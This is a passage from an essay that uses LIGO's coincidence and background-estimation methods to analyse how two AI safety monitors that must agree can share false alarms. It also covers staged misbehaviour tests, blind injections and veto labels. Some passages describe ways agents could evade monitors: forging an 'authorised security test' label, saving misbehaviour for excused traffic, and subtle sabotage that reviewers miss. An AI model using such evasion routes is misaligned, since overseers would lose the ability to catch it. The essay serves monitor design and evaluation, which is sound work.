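In one example, a four-month run has about 4,500 triggers at each site. The typical error is about 30% with 100 slides, falls to 2% by around 20,000, and does not improve with more slides. In a second, deliberately extreme example, one detector has a single trigger in the whole run and the other has two per second. The error is about 100% however many slides the analysts use, because they have only one trigger from which to estimate the first detector's rate.

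Changes in the noise cause a different kind of error. Suppose glitches become three times as common at both sites during the same third of each day. The true rate of accidental pairs then averages 3.7 times the quiet rate. Long slides pair busy hours at one site with quiet hours at the other, so they give an estimate of only 2.8 times the quiet rate, about a quarter too low. Usman and colleagues therefore advise against analysing together periods with substantially different data quality.

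Real signals can also distort the estimate. A slide separates a wave's two triggers, but each trigger stays in the data and can pair with a glitch at the other site. A strong signal can therefore make the noise look worse than it is. One remedy is to find all the pairs in the unshifted data and delete their triggers before sliding.

Capano, Dent and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance*, tested this remedy on simulated data for which they could calculate the right answer. They ran 14 experiments, each with 100,000 simulated observing runs. Three teams estimated the probability that noise would produce the strongest pair in each run, once with all the triggers and once after deleting those that had formed pairs.

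Among runs that contained only noise, one in 10,000 should have received a probability of 10⁻⁴ or lower. When the teams kept every trigger, the results matched this within counting error. When they deleted the pairs, about three times as many runs as expected fell below 10⁻⁴, and about seven times as many in the experiment with the most realistic noise. Capano and colleagues trace the difference to rare runs, roughly one in 1,000, in which the strongest glitch at a site forms a pair by chance. Deleting that pair removes the evidence that the site produces such strong glitches.

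Keeping every trigger causes the opposite error when real signals are common. In one experiment, about 500 of the 100,000 runs had a strong signal that registered in only one detector. In those runs, the signal formed so many strong accidental pairs in the slides that real detections looked much less certain. Deleting the pairs found in the unshifted data cannot fix this, because such a signal is not in any of them. Deleting those pairs did give the right probability on average across runs, but Capano and colleagues recommended keeping every trigger for a first detection. The resulting estimate may be cautious enough to miss a real discovery, but that caution does not create false ones.

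LIGO followed this approach for GW150914 by leaving its triggers in the time slides. Once the analysts had accepted that event as real, they removed it and recalculated the background for the weaker pair of 12 October, which gave that pair a false alarm rate of one per 2.3 years.

All these methods assume that noise at the two sites is unrelated. If one disturbance caused a glitch at both sites, a time slide would separate the two glitches just as it separates the two signals from a real wave, so the background estimate would leave out such coincidences. This is why time slides fail for two detectors at the same site, and why LIGO has to look for shared disturbances in other ways.

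### Joseph Weber's coincidences

Physicists compared detectors at different time offsets long before LIGO. In the 1960s Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built the first gravitational-wave detectors, heavy metal bars that would vibrate when a wave passed. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660‐Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) describes 17 significant coincidences in three months between bars in Maryland and at Argonne National Laboratory, 1,000 km apart.

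Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973) later used a computer to count the coincidences. They estimated how many were accidental by repeating the count with a series of delays between the two records, which is essentially the time-slide method. They reported significantly more coincidences at zero delay than at the other delays.

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, attacked these results in *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, a December 1974 letter in Physics Today. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found a programming error that created false coincidences when a signal fell at the very beginning or end of a block of data. This error had produced nearly all of the supposedly real coincidences on a four-day tape that Douglass checked.

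The letter also describes a comparison between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar at Rochester. Lee and Weber (1974), in *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland*, counted 391 coincidences in one week, against 338 that they attributed to chance. Garwin gives the excess as 2.6 standard deviations. It appeared at a delay of 1.2 seconds, which seemed right because the Rochester clock was known to be off by about that much. But the Maryland group had assumed that both records used the same time zone, when one used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time. The records were about four hours apart, so no gravitational wave could have caused the excess.

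Weber's group had accidentally run a time slide. An analysis that finds a signal at a four-hour offset can presumably find one at zero offset when nothing is there. Chance alone produces an excess of 2.6 standard deviations about once in 200 tries, which is not very rare if analysts try several methods and report the best result.

Garwin's colleague James Levine showed how easily this can happen. He generated two streams of random numbers, divided them into 40 segments and tried three thresholds for each stream. For each segment, he kept whichever of the nine threshold combinations gave the most coincidences at zero delay. The total at zero delay was 258 above the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of about six standard deviations. The other delays measured the chance rate correctly, but Levine had chosen the thresholds to favour zero delay.

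Weber replied that Maryland had corrected the programming error and published the new results, and that the corrected data showed an even larger excess. He also wrote that the group had never claimed a positive result from the Rochester comparison in a journal or at a meeting. Few physicists were convinced, and by 1975, according to Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, the consensus was that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated. According to slides from a talk published by LIGO (2014), Weber never carried out a blind analysis, in which researchers fix their methods before they can see the result.

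LIGO's analysts were more careful. They configured PyCBC using data from before the search period and stopped all tuning when the burst search reported GW150914. A company testing a pair of AI monitors should choose its prompts and thresholds on one set of transcripts and measure agreement on another. Otherwise it could repeat Levine's demonstration by trying nine pairs of thresholds and keeping the one that makes the monitors look best.

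### Shuffling the flags of AI monitors

Wąs and colleagues point out that their results apply to any experiment that looks for coincidences between two sources of triggers. The equivalent of a time slide for AI monitors would be to pair one monitor's verdict on one transcript with the other monitor's verdict on a different transcript. If both verdicts are flags, the agreement must be accidental. Capano and colleagues note that using every possible slide amounts to pairing every trigger at one site with every trigger at the other, except the pairs in the unshifted data. A company could similarly use every mismatched pair of transcripts.

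Unfortunately, the result is not very informative. Suppose there are N transcripts, the first monitor flags a of them, the second flags b, and c transcripts get a flag from both. There are N(N − 1) ways to pair one monitor's verdict with the other's verdict on a different transcript. The share of these in which both verdicts are flags is:

(ab − c) / [N(N − 1)] ≈ (a/N) × (b/N)

This is the product of the two flag rates, which the company could have calculated without shuffling. The company wants to know c, but c has almost no effect on the result.

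Two monitors might each flag 1% of the same 10,000 benign transcripts. Their mistakes could be unrelated, or an odd but harmless command in 60 of the transcripts could mislead both monitors.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from the first monitor | 100 | 100 |
| Flags from the second monitor | 100 | 100 |
| Transcripts that both flag | 1 | 60 |
| Joint flags predicted by shuffling | 1 | 1 |

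Shuffling predicts one joint flag in each case. When the monitors share mistakes, a company that trusted this prediction would attribute the other 59 joint flags to real misbehaviour, even though every transcript is benign.

LIGO's time slides also rely on multiplication. GstLAL, the other program that searched for GW150914, skips the slides and multiplies the noise distributions of the two sites directly. This works because gravitational waves are almost the only thing that connects simultaneous events at Hanford and Livingston, so breaking that connection leaves ordinary noise. Two monitors that read the same transcript are connected by everything in it, including the harmless oddities that cause false alarms, and shuffling breaks all of these connections.

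Shuffling only among similar transcripts would preserve some of the mistakes that the monitors share. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts come from 100 tasks with 100 transcripts each, and one task is so confusing that each monitor flags half of its transcripts. Shuffling within that task predicts 25 joint flags, while shuffling across all the tasks predicts one. Shuffling within tasks captures mistakes caused by a confusing task, but it still misses those caused by an odd command in a single transcript.

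Shuffling can also test the stricter rule that two monitors must flag the same offence. If an AI model decides whether the monitors' explanations match, a company could give it explanations from two different transcripts, the same kind of check that Weber's group ran by accident. These explanations cannot describe the same event, so the model should almost always reject the match. If it often accepts, it is probably responding to vague wording that would fit many transcripts, and its matches on real pairs are weak evidence that the monitors flagged the same offence.

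### Counting joint false alarms directly

Unlike LIGO, AI companies can obtain data without any signals. People can read transcripts, pick out the benign ones and count how often both monitors flag the same one. This count includes shared mistakes as well as accidental agreement, so it measures the false alarm rate of the coincidence rule.

However, this takes a lot of reading. MALT, the transcript collection that Hall and Thompson used, has 1,014 transcripts that human reviewers judged benign. If two monitors each flagged 5% of these and made unrelated mistakes, they would both flag the same two or three on average, so 25 joint flags would be clear evidence of shared mistakes. But if each monitor flagged only 1%, the expected number of joint flags would be 0.1. Even finding none would show only that the joint rate was probably below 0.3%, which is 30 times the 0.01% that independence predicts.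 Confirming a rate as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign transcripts with no joint flags. LIGO analysts can use sixteen days of data to simulate hundreds of thousands of years by recombining the glitches, but that method assumes independence, so a company cannot use it to test whether its monitors are independent.

A less laborious method is to run both monitors on ordinary traffic and read only the transcripts that both flag. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, two independent monitors produced 164 alarms, of which 100 were false. A reviewer could read all of them and estimate the joint false alarm rate to within about 20%. If the monitors shared many mistakes, there would be thousands of alarms, but reading a random sample of a few hundred would be enough. So the first premise looks sound, provided that the reviewers can recognise misbehaviour. If they mistake subtle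 sabotage for harmless behaviour, they will count correct alarms as false.

### Injections and the Big Dog

LIGO measures how many real signals it misses by using injections, which are artificial signals that staff add to the data or create physically by pushing on the detector's mirrors. Staff know exactly what they added and when, so they can check what share of these signals the search finds. Alarms alone can't provide this measurement because missed signals don't trigger alarms.

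The share of artificial signals, or injections, that a search finds is only meaningful if they resemble real signals. Usman and colleagues explain that this share gives the search's sensitivity directly if analysts draw the injections from the same distribution as real sources. Most real sources are too far away to detect, so matching this distribution would waste most of the injections. Usman and colleagues therefore spread theirs evenly over a range of distances, from those at which the search always finds a source to those at which it never does. Analysts must then weight the results to match the real distribution.

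LIGO and Virgo sometimes kept the injections secret from the people analysing the data. A few selected members could add signals without telling anyone else, and they kept a record of what they had done in a sealed envelope. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* lists six blind injections and blind injection tests during LIGO's sixth observing run.

The last of them, on 16 September 2010, became known as the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major. LIGO tells the story on its website. Both LIGO detectors registered a strong signal, and the scientists on duty asked for telescopes to search for a matching flash of light. After months of work, analysts calculated that noise would produce such an event about once in 7,000 years. The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves and voted unanimously that the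 evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, in front of about 300 people, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was fake.

The test showed that the whole process worked, from the first alert to the final vote. It also revealed that the injection team had used old software with an outdated waveform and a sign error at one detector, which led the analysts to infer the wrong type of source and the wrong part of the sky. Capano and colleagues add that the exercise drew attention to how strong signals can distort time slides, a problem they later studied.

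Slides published by LIGO (2017) describe a psychological benefit of not knowing whether an event was real or fake. Scientists had a reason to doubt their first belief, whether they hoped for a Nobel Prize or assumed the event was fake.

### Staged misbehaviour as an injection

For AI monitors, the equivalent of an injection is staged misbehaviour. A company writes or generates transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, mixes them with ordinary ones and counts how many of the harmful ones the monitors flag.

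The test should also cover everything that happens after a flag. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* finds that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters may discard some flagged attacks, and the coincidence rule is one such filter.

A blind test in the style of the Big Dog would cover the whole chain, including the reviewers. A few employees could insert staged cases into real traffic and keep a sealed list of them. LIGO could leave its envelope closed for six months, but a company may have to decide within minutes whether to shut down an agent. Reviewers might also dismiss a real incident as a drill, so the company would need a rule that everyone treats each alarm as real until someone with access to the list has checked it.

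Staged misbehaviour is harder to make realistic than a simulated gravitational wave. General relativity predicts the signal from a merger, but no comparable theory predicts how an AI agent will misbehave. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how researchers generated the test cases. A detection rate therefore means little without a description of its test cases. If a monitor catches 95% of obvious cases and 40% of subtle ones, a test set that is nine-tenths obvious gives a detection rate of about 90%. If half of real cases are subtle, the true rate is about 68%.

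Real cases found by hand avoid the problem of artificial examples, but they leave out whatever people overlooked. The UK institute, AISI, checked a monitor that detects cheating against examples its staff had identified manually, but it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds on the amount of cheating. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. It seems best to use both kinds of case and report the results separately.

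To measure how well two monitors work together, a company should run both on the same staged cases and count how many both of them flag. Their individual detection rates don't determine this number. If each monitor catches 80% of the cases, both could flag anywhere from 60%, if they never miss the same case, to 80%, if they always miss the same ones. If their misses are independent, the expected figure is 64%. With 100 staged cases, the margin of error around 64% is about nine percentage points either way, so a test of that size could easily fail to distinguish independent misses from partly shared ones.

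## Disturbances that reach both detectors

The second premise is that false flags arise independently in different monitors. LIGO makes the same assumption about glitches at Hanford and Livingston, which is plausible because the sites are 3,000 km apart. But LIGO has also run a pair of detectors whose glitches were not independent, and its analysts had to work out how much evidence agreement between those two provided.

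### Two detectors in the same tubes

LIGO called its observing periods before 2015 science runs. During the first five, Hanford had two detectors, H1 with 4 km arms and H2 with 2 km arms, and their laser beams ran through the same vacuum tubes. A passing truck, a low-flying aeroplane or a jump in the mains voltage could disturb both detectors at once.

In *A Search For Gravitational Waves from Perturbed Black Hole Ringdowns in LIGO*, Goggin (2008) looked for the waves that a black hole gives off as it settles down after a merger, and investigated the strongest coincidences one by one. The strongest coincidence between H1 and H2 had an SNR of 1,300 in H1 and 30 in H2. A magnetometer registered a glitch at the same time, though Goggin could not firmly link the two. The second strongest was clearly not a gravitational wave, because many of the magnetometers, accelerometers and microphones at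 the site also registered a disturbance during it.

Time slides leave out coincidences like these. If disturbances that reach both detectors occur at a rate R_shared, the true rate of false coincidences is roughly:

R_false = 2τR₁R₂ + R_shared

Time slides measure only the first term. Suppose each detector has one trigger every 100 seconds, the window τ is 15 ms, and 1% of the triggers come from shared disturbances. Time slides would predict about one false coincidence every four days, but the actual rate would be about nine a day.

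Goggin's search shows the effect in real data. The table compares the number of coincidences that time slides predicted for the whole run with the number Goggin found in a small sample of unshifted data.

| Pair | Predicted for the whole run | Found in the sample | Found as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and Livingston | 620 | 53 | 8.5% |
| H2 and Livingston | 800 | 69 | 8.6% |
| H1 and H2 | 150 | 21 | 14% |

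If time slides had worked equally well for all three pairs, the sample would have contained about 13 H1–H2 coincidences instead of 21. The sample is small, but the full run also had more H1–H2 coincidences than predicted, while the pairs that included Livingston had no such excess.

### What searches did with the Hanford pair

LIGO's analysts suspected this problem from the start. *First upper limits from LIGO on gravitational wave bursts* calls the assumption of unrelated noise "questionable" for H1 and H2, although that search found no evidence of brief shared disturbances. As a simple precaution, described in *Report on the first binary black hole inspiral search in LIGO data*, analysts shifted Livingston's data against Hanford's but never H1 against H2, so any disturbance common to the Hanford detectors stayed in the background estimate. According to *First LIGO search for gravitational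 wave bursts from cosmic (super)strings* (2009), this amounts to treating the two as a single source of triggers.

*Search for gravitational waves from binary black hole inspiral, merger and ringdown* (2011) reports discarding every event that H1 and H2 registered but Livingston did not, because nobody could estimate how many such events noise would produce. Babak and colleagues describe the same policy.

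Although agreement between H1 and H2 was only weak evidence for a wave, the two were still useful together. They should respond to a real wave in the same way, so a disagreement could be strong evidence against one. Babak and colleagues describe a test that rejected a pair of triggers if the two detectors implied very different distances to the source. H1 was also about twice as sensitive as H2, so a signal that registered in H2 should have registered in H1 too. Goggin used this to dismiss three coincidences between H2 and Livingston that H1 had missed while running normally.

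Two AI monitors that share many mistakes could be useful in the same way if one is known to catch nearly everything the other catches. A flag from the weaker monitor alone would then probably be false. Without that knowledge, the flag might be correct and the stronger monitor might have missed the problem.

### Counting without shifting: GRB 070201

On 1 February 2007, satellites detected a short gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of high-energy light, from a direction that overlapped the Andromeda galaxy. Merging neutron stars can cause such bursts, and a merger that close should have been easy for LIGO to detect. But Livingston and Virgo were not taking data. Only H1 and H2 were running, so discarding events was not an option.

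Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2007), in *Implications for the Origin of GRB 070201 from LIGO Observations*, estimated the number of false coincidences without shifting anything:

1. They chose a window of 180 seconds around the burst, from two minutes before it to one minute after.
2. They took 313 other stretches of 180 seconds from the hours before and after, leaving out bad data.
3. They searched every stretch in exactly the same way, with H1 and H2 in their true alignment.
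4. They counted the coincidences, and found an average of 2.4 per stretch.

The window around the burst contained no coincidences. If coincidences occur at random, about 9% of such windows should have none, so this was not surprising. The analysts then added simulated signals to the data to check what they could have detected, and ruled out a merger in Andromeda with more than 99% confidence.

The method counts shared disturbances along with accidental ones, so it works even when the detectors' noise is correlated. It requires that something other than the detectors identify the time of interest, as the satellites did here, and that the comparison stretches resemble the window around the burst. Its main drawback is that it uses up data quickly. With 313 stretches, analysts cannot tell whether noise would produce a very strong event once a month or once in a thousand years.

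The same team also searched for bursts of any shape by measuring how closely the outputs of H1 and H2 matched. For that search they did shift H1 against H2, and the results were consistent with those from unshifted data. So time slides between detectors that share an environment are not always misleading. However, the comparison used only three hours of data, and a rare disturbance could easily not occur in that time.

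### Shared noise that more data cannot remove

H1 and H2 caused more trouble in a search for the gravitational-wave background, the combined signal of many sources too faint or too numerous to detect individually. This search multiplies the outputs of two detectors and sums the product over a long time T. A real background's contribution grows in proportion to T, while that of unrelated noise grows only as √T, so a long enough search can find a signal far weaker than the noise.

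Noise that is common to both detectors also grows in proportion to T. The expected result is then:

measured background = true background + η

Here η is the contribution from shared noise. Collecting more data makes the measurement more precise but does not reduce η.

*Searching for stochastic gravitational waves* (Aasi, Abadie and colleagues, 2014) describes an attempt to remove noise shared by two detectors at the same site. Such a pair is potentially ten times as sensitive to a gravitational-wave background as the Hanford and Livingston pair. The team compared both detectors with 172 environmental sensor channels and discarded frequencies at which the same sensor was correlated with both. They also shifted one detector's data by a second, which removes any correlation due to a gravitational-wave background but not one due to a steady hum, so any correlation that remained was probably noise.

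Much of the shared noise came from sound, ground motion and mains electricity, but some reached both detectors in a less obvious way. When staff shook the end cap of the 4 km tube, the vibration appeared in both detectors, although the nearest part of H2 was 2 km away. Stray light from each laser probably bounced off the same moving surface and returned to that laser's detector.

The clean-up worked between 460 and 1,000 Hz, where the team set a limit on the background about 180 times stricter than the previous one. Between 40 and 460 Hz, a band that includes LIGO's most sensitive frequencies, they could not remove enough noise to measure a background or set a limit.

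An AI company would have a similar problem if it estimated how common misbehaviour is by counting the transcripts that two monitors both flag. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but the monitors' shared mistakes would inflate it by the same proportion at any sample size.

### Disturbances that reach both Hanford and Livingston

The distance between the sites keeps a passing truck or aeroplane from disturbing both detectors, but other disturbances can reach both. In LIGO's fourth science run, the noise at Hanford and Livingston matched at a series of frequencies exactly 1 Hz apart. Aasi and colleagues explain that the cause was an electronic pulse sent once a second to keep each site's data recorders in step with GPS. Both sites used the same kind of timing signal, even though their ground, weather and power supplies were different.

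AI monitors could have an equivalent weakness in the software that prepares transcripts for them. Suppose this software shortens long transcripts and drops the message in which a user gave permission to delete some files. Every monitor that reads the shortened version may then flag the deletion, even if different companies built them.

Natural magnetic fields can reach both detectors. Lightning strikes Earth tens of times a second, and together the strikes produce faint magnetic waves, called Schumann resonances, that circle the planet. In *Characterization of transient noise in Advanced LIGO relevant to gravitational wave signal GW150914*, Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016) judge these fields too weak to produce strong signals in the detectors. The fields matter more in searches for the gravitational-wave background, which add up months of data and therefore also add up very weak shared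 noise. Aasi and colleagues warn that global magnetic fields could make LIGO's newer detectors ten times less sensitive to a background.

Since time slides cannot reveal a shared disturbance, the 203,000-year figure for GW150914 did not rule one out. The 2016 study of transient noise describes how LIGO checked for one directly. Thanks to their earlier tests with artificial magnetic fields, staff could convert a magnetometer reading into the size of the false signal it would cause. The main checks found the following:

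| Possible cause | What the records showed at the time of GW150914 |
|---|---|
| Magnetic fields | Two Livingston magnetometers registered excess power, at least 40 times too weak |
| Lightning | About 60 strikes worldwide in that second, including a very strong one over Burkina Faso; the magnetic disturbance was at least 1,000 times too weak |
| Radio signals | No excess in any receiver |
| Cosmic rays | No event in Hanford's cosmic-ray detector |
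| Earthquakes | Two of magnitude 2.1 within 20 minutes; ground motion about ten times too small |
| People | Only control room operators on site; no sign of interference in person or over the internet |

These checks are convincing because the sensors are more sensitive to the environment than the detectors are. A magnetic field strong enough to imitate GW150914 would have shown up clearly in the magnetometer readings. The checks cannot exclude a disturbance that no sensor measures, but it would also have had to reach the two sites 7 ms apart and produce a signal like that of a black-hole merger.

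### The dispute over leftover noise

Some physicists outside LIGO still doubted that the noise at the two sites was independent. When LIGO announced GW150914, it published a figure showing the data from each site, a predicted waveform, and the residuals, or what remained after subtracting the waveform from the data. If the waveform is right, the residuals should be ordinary noise, uncorrelated between the sites. Creswell and colleagues found that they were correlated, most strongly when one site's residuals were shifted by about 7 ms, the same as the delay between the signal's arrivals at the two sites.

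Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914*, repeated the calculation and found the same match. But LIGO had made the figure to illustrate the discovery and had adjusted its waveform by eye. Subtracting a slightly wrong waveform leaves a little of the real signal in both sites' data, with the real signal's delay. So Nielsen and colleagues instead subtracted the waveform that a detailed analysis had found to fit best.

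The strength of the match fell from 0.80 to 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the same test on simulated noise with no connection between the sites, the noise would match as well as the original residuals about once in 1,000 tries, and as well as the new ones about 40% of the time. LIGO's estimate of the false alarm rate never used these residuals.

The reply's explanation of this match seems right to me, though it removes the evidence for shared noise without proving there was none.

 

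AI companies could make the same mistake as someone misreading the figure. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 transcripts benign but overlook harm in 50 of them. Two independent monitors that each catch 80% of harmful cases would both flag about 32 of the 50, while chance would produce only one joint flag among the rest. These joint flags would look like shared mistakes, even though almost all of them would be correct. A company should reread the transcripts that both monitors flagged before concluding that the monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

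### Auxiliary sensors and vetoes

LIGO uses vetoes, which are rules for discarding data or triggers when an auxiliary measurement indicates a problem. For the most serious problems, such as a broken component, analysts discard the whole stretch of data. For problems that are only likely, Babak and colleagues describe a compromise in which analysts search the data twice, once with the doubtful stretches and once without. A strong signal in a doubtful stretch can then still count, and the extra noise there does not hide weak signals elsewhere.

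Vetoes made no real difference to GW150914, which was stronger than any background event even without them. But for the weaker candidate of 12 October 2015, they reduced the probability that noise would produce such an event during the search from 14% to 2%, according to the 2016 noise study.

Many glitches have no known cause, however. In the week around GW150914, programs that look for links between glitches and auxiliary measurements removed 6% of the glitches at Hanford and 2% at Livingston by discarding 0.1% of the observing time. That is 20 to 60 times as many glitches as discarding the same amount of data at random would remove, but most glitches remained.

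A veto is safe only if a real gravitational wave cannot trigger it. Some auxiliary channels measure the light or the mirrors inside the detector, and may respond to a wave as well as to a fault. A veto based on such a channel could delete real signals. To check, analysts compare the share of physical injections the veto removes with the share of all data it removes. A veto that covers 1% of the data should remove about one injection in 100. If it removes ten in 100, it is probably responding to the injections, and analysts should not use it.

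### Two monitors and one odd transcript

Two AI monitors that read the same transcript are in much the same position as H1 and H2. An agent might write a working exploit because a client hired it to test the client's own software. It might write a story in which a robot plots against its makers, or delete a dummy database inside a test harness, the software that runs an agent through practice tasks. All three actions are harmless, but they look suspicious to any monitor that does not know the context.

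Such transcripts can cause most of the joint false alarms even if they are rare. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, two independent monitors raised about 100 joint false alarms. Suppose instead that 5% of each monitor's false flags, about 500, fall on the same odd transcripts, which mislead both. Joint false alarms rise to about 590, and the share of alarms that are real falls from 39% to 10%.

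Shuffling the monitors' verdicts would hide these 500 cases, just as sliding H1 against H2 hid shared disturbances. A company should therefore follow the GRB 070201 search and count joint flags on known-benign transcripts, taking both verdicts from the same transcript. These transcripts should also resemble the ones under suspicion. Suppose both monitors flag 12 of a new customer's 200 security-testing sessions. This would look alarming against a company-wide joint false alarm rate of 0.01%, which predicts 0.02 joint false alarms in 200 sessions. But if both monitors also flag 6% of benign security-testing sessions, the company should expect 12 joint flags even when all 200 sessions are benign.

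### Labels that excuse a transcript

A company might prefer to veto unusual transcripts by ignoring flags on anything labelled as security research, fiction or a test. Under LIGO's safety rule, misbehaviour must not be able to produce the label. If the label comes from the transcript, an agent can write "authorised security test" in a comment and then break into a system, and a user can make the same false claim in a prompt. A safer label would come from a record that neither can edit, such as a signed testing contract or a job list that the company fixed before the agent started.

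The company can also test a label with staged misbehaviour. If the label covers 3% of ordinary traffic but exempts 40 of 200 staged attacks, or 20%, it is unsafe. Passing this test is less reassuring than it is for LIGO, because an agent, unlike a gravitational wave, may learn what triggers a veto and find a trick that nobody thought to stage. The company therefore still needs to keep the label out of the agent's reach.

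Even if nobody can forge a label, excusing all the traffic it covers would miss real misbehaviour. MALT, METR's collection of transcripts from agents working on test tasks, contains many real cases of cheating, and a rule that excused everything in a test harness would have dismissed them all. An agent that can tell when it is in excused traffic could also save its misbehaviour for then. LIGO's treatment of doubtful data suggests a better policy, which is to keep monitoring the labelled transcripts but require stronger evidence before raising an alarm.

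### Where benign transcripts can come from

LIGO can find quiet data by looking at other times, but an AI company has to establish that its comparison transcripts are benign. Choosing transcripts that the monitors did not flag would not work, because there would then be no joint false alarms by definition. Ideally, reviewers would not see the monitors' verdicts, because a monitor's persuasive explanation could sway them.

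There are several possible sources, each with a weakness:

- **Reviewed samples of real traffic** are the most representative, but reviewing them is slow and people overlook subtle misbehaviour.
- **Tasks with checkable results** need less reading. A company can compare every file before and after a session, for example, though this only rules out harm that leaves a trace in the files.
- **Recordings of trusted people doing the same work** are very likely to be benign, but people do not write or work like AI agents.
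- **Commissioned odd tasks**, such as harmless security research, provide many examples of what misleads monitors, but they make up a much larger share of the test set than of real traffic.

The company can fix the last problem if it knows how common each kind of task is. Suppose 1% of benign transcripts are odd, and both monitors flag 20% of the odd ones but only 0.01% of the rest. The joint false alarm rate is then 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.21%, and odd transcripts account for 95% of it. A random sample of 1,000 benign transcripts would contain only about ten odd ones, too few to measure the 20% well. Reviewing 200 odd transcripts separately would measure it to within about six percentage points. But if the odd share of traffic later grows from 1% to 3%, the joint rate nearly triples, even though neither monitor has changed.

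Formal guarantees depend on the same condition. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set a monitor's alarm threshold using cases that already have safety labels. With n benign cases, of which the monitor wrongly flags a share r, one version of their method accepts a threshold if:

n/(n + 1) × r + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest false alarm rate that the company will tolerate. The same rule could set a shared threshold for two monitors, with r as the share of benign cases that both flag. For a target of 0.01%, the company would need at least 9,999 benign transcripts, even if the monitors never both flagged one. The rule keeps the false alarm rate within the target on average over many possible test sets. To be 95% confident that the rate is within the target for one particular test set, the company would still need the roughly 30,000 transcripts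 calculated earlier.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the cases the monitor will handle in use. Schirmer and colleagues also note that safety labels are unavailable while a monitor is running, so a company cannot directly detect a change in the false alarm rate. It can instead watch for a new customer, a new kind of task, a new version of the agent or other changes in the traffic, and then recount the joint false alarms on fresh benign transcripts.

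## How often AI monitors make the same mistakes

Odd but benign transcripts can mislead two AI monitors at once, and even a small share of such transcripts produces many joint false alarms. How much this matters depends on how often real monitors err on the same cases. Most of the evidence comes from language models that do similar work, such as grading answers or judging whether claims are true, and their errors overlap a lot.

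### A formula for shared errors

Suppose two monitors read the same benign transcripts, and the first wrongly flags a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. The share that both wrongly flag is:

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two monitors have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, both will err on a fraction p₁p₂ of transcripts, on average. The difference between the actual overlap and p₁p₂ depends on the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and grows as the monitors err on the same transcripts more often.

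*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for pairs of models that judge the same claims. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two monitors. The overlap cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two monitors cannot share more mistakes than the more accurate one makes. If their false alarm rates are 10% and 5%, they both flag 0.5% of benign transcripts when their errors are independent, and at most 5% however correlated their errors are.

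In the earlier example of a million transcripts, 100 were harmful, and each monitor flagged 1% of benign transcripts and 80% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens when both must agree and their errors are correlated.

| ρ | Joint false alarms | Harmful transcripts caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 64 | 24% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 66 | 6% |
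| 0.3 | 3,070 | 69 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 6,040 | 74 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 80 | 0.8% |

A correlation of only 0.01 between monitors doubles the number of false alarms compared with independent monitors. A correlation of 0.3 multiplies it by about 30, while the number of harmful transcripts caught rises only from 64 to 69.

When two monitors have the same error rate, the formula gives the same result as if the second monitor copied the first one's verdict on a share ρ of the transcripts and judged the rest independently. A fully independent second monitor would confirm 1% of the first monitor's false flags on benign transcripts and 80% of its correct flags on harmful ones. Copying 30% of the verdicts raises the share of false flags confirmed to about 31%, but raises the share of correct flags confirmed only to 86%.

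Requiring agreement is still useful at ρ = 0.3, because it removes more than two-thirds of a single monitor's 9,999 false alarms. It avoids 619 false alarms for each additional miss, the same as with independent monitors, because copying reduces the false alarms avoided and the additional misses by the same proportion. But reviewers still have more than 3,000 alarms to read, of which only 69 are real.

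The correlation may also differ between benign and harmful transcripts. Ideally it would be low on benign ones and high on harmful ones. LIGO comes close to this, since most glitches at its two sites are unrelated and a real wave reaches both. If two AI monitors instead had a correlation of 0.3 on benign transcripts and 0 on harmful ones, requiring agreement would avoid only about 430 false alarms per additional miss.

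A value of ρ is hard to interpret without the monitors' error rates. If one monitor flags 1% of benign transcripts and the other flags 10%, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.30. At that value, the second monitor flags every benign transcript that the first one flags.

### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million test cases. The programs rarely failed, but several failed on the same case much more often than independence predicts. One reason is that some parts of a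 problem are harder than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes in the same places.

Two AI monitors can make the same mistakes even if they have nothing in common except the transcripts they read. Suppose 1% of benign transcripts are odd. Each monitor flags half of the odd ones and 0.5% of the rest, and within each group the two monitors err independently. Each then flags about 1% of benign transcripts, but both flag about 0.25%, which is 25 times the rate expected if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is about 0.25.

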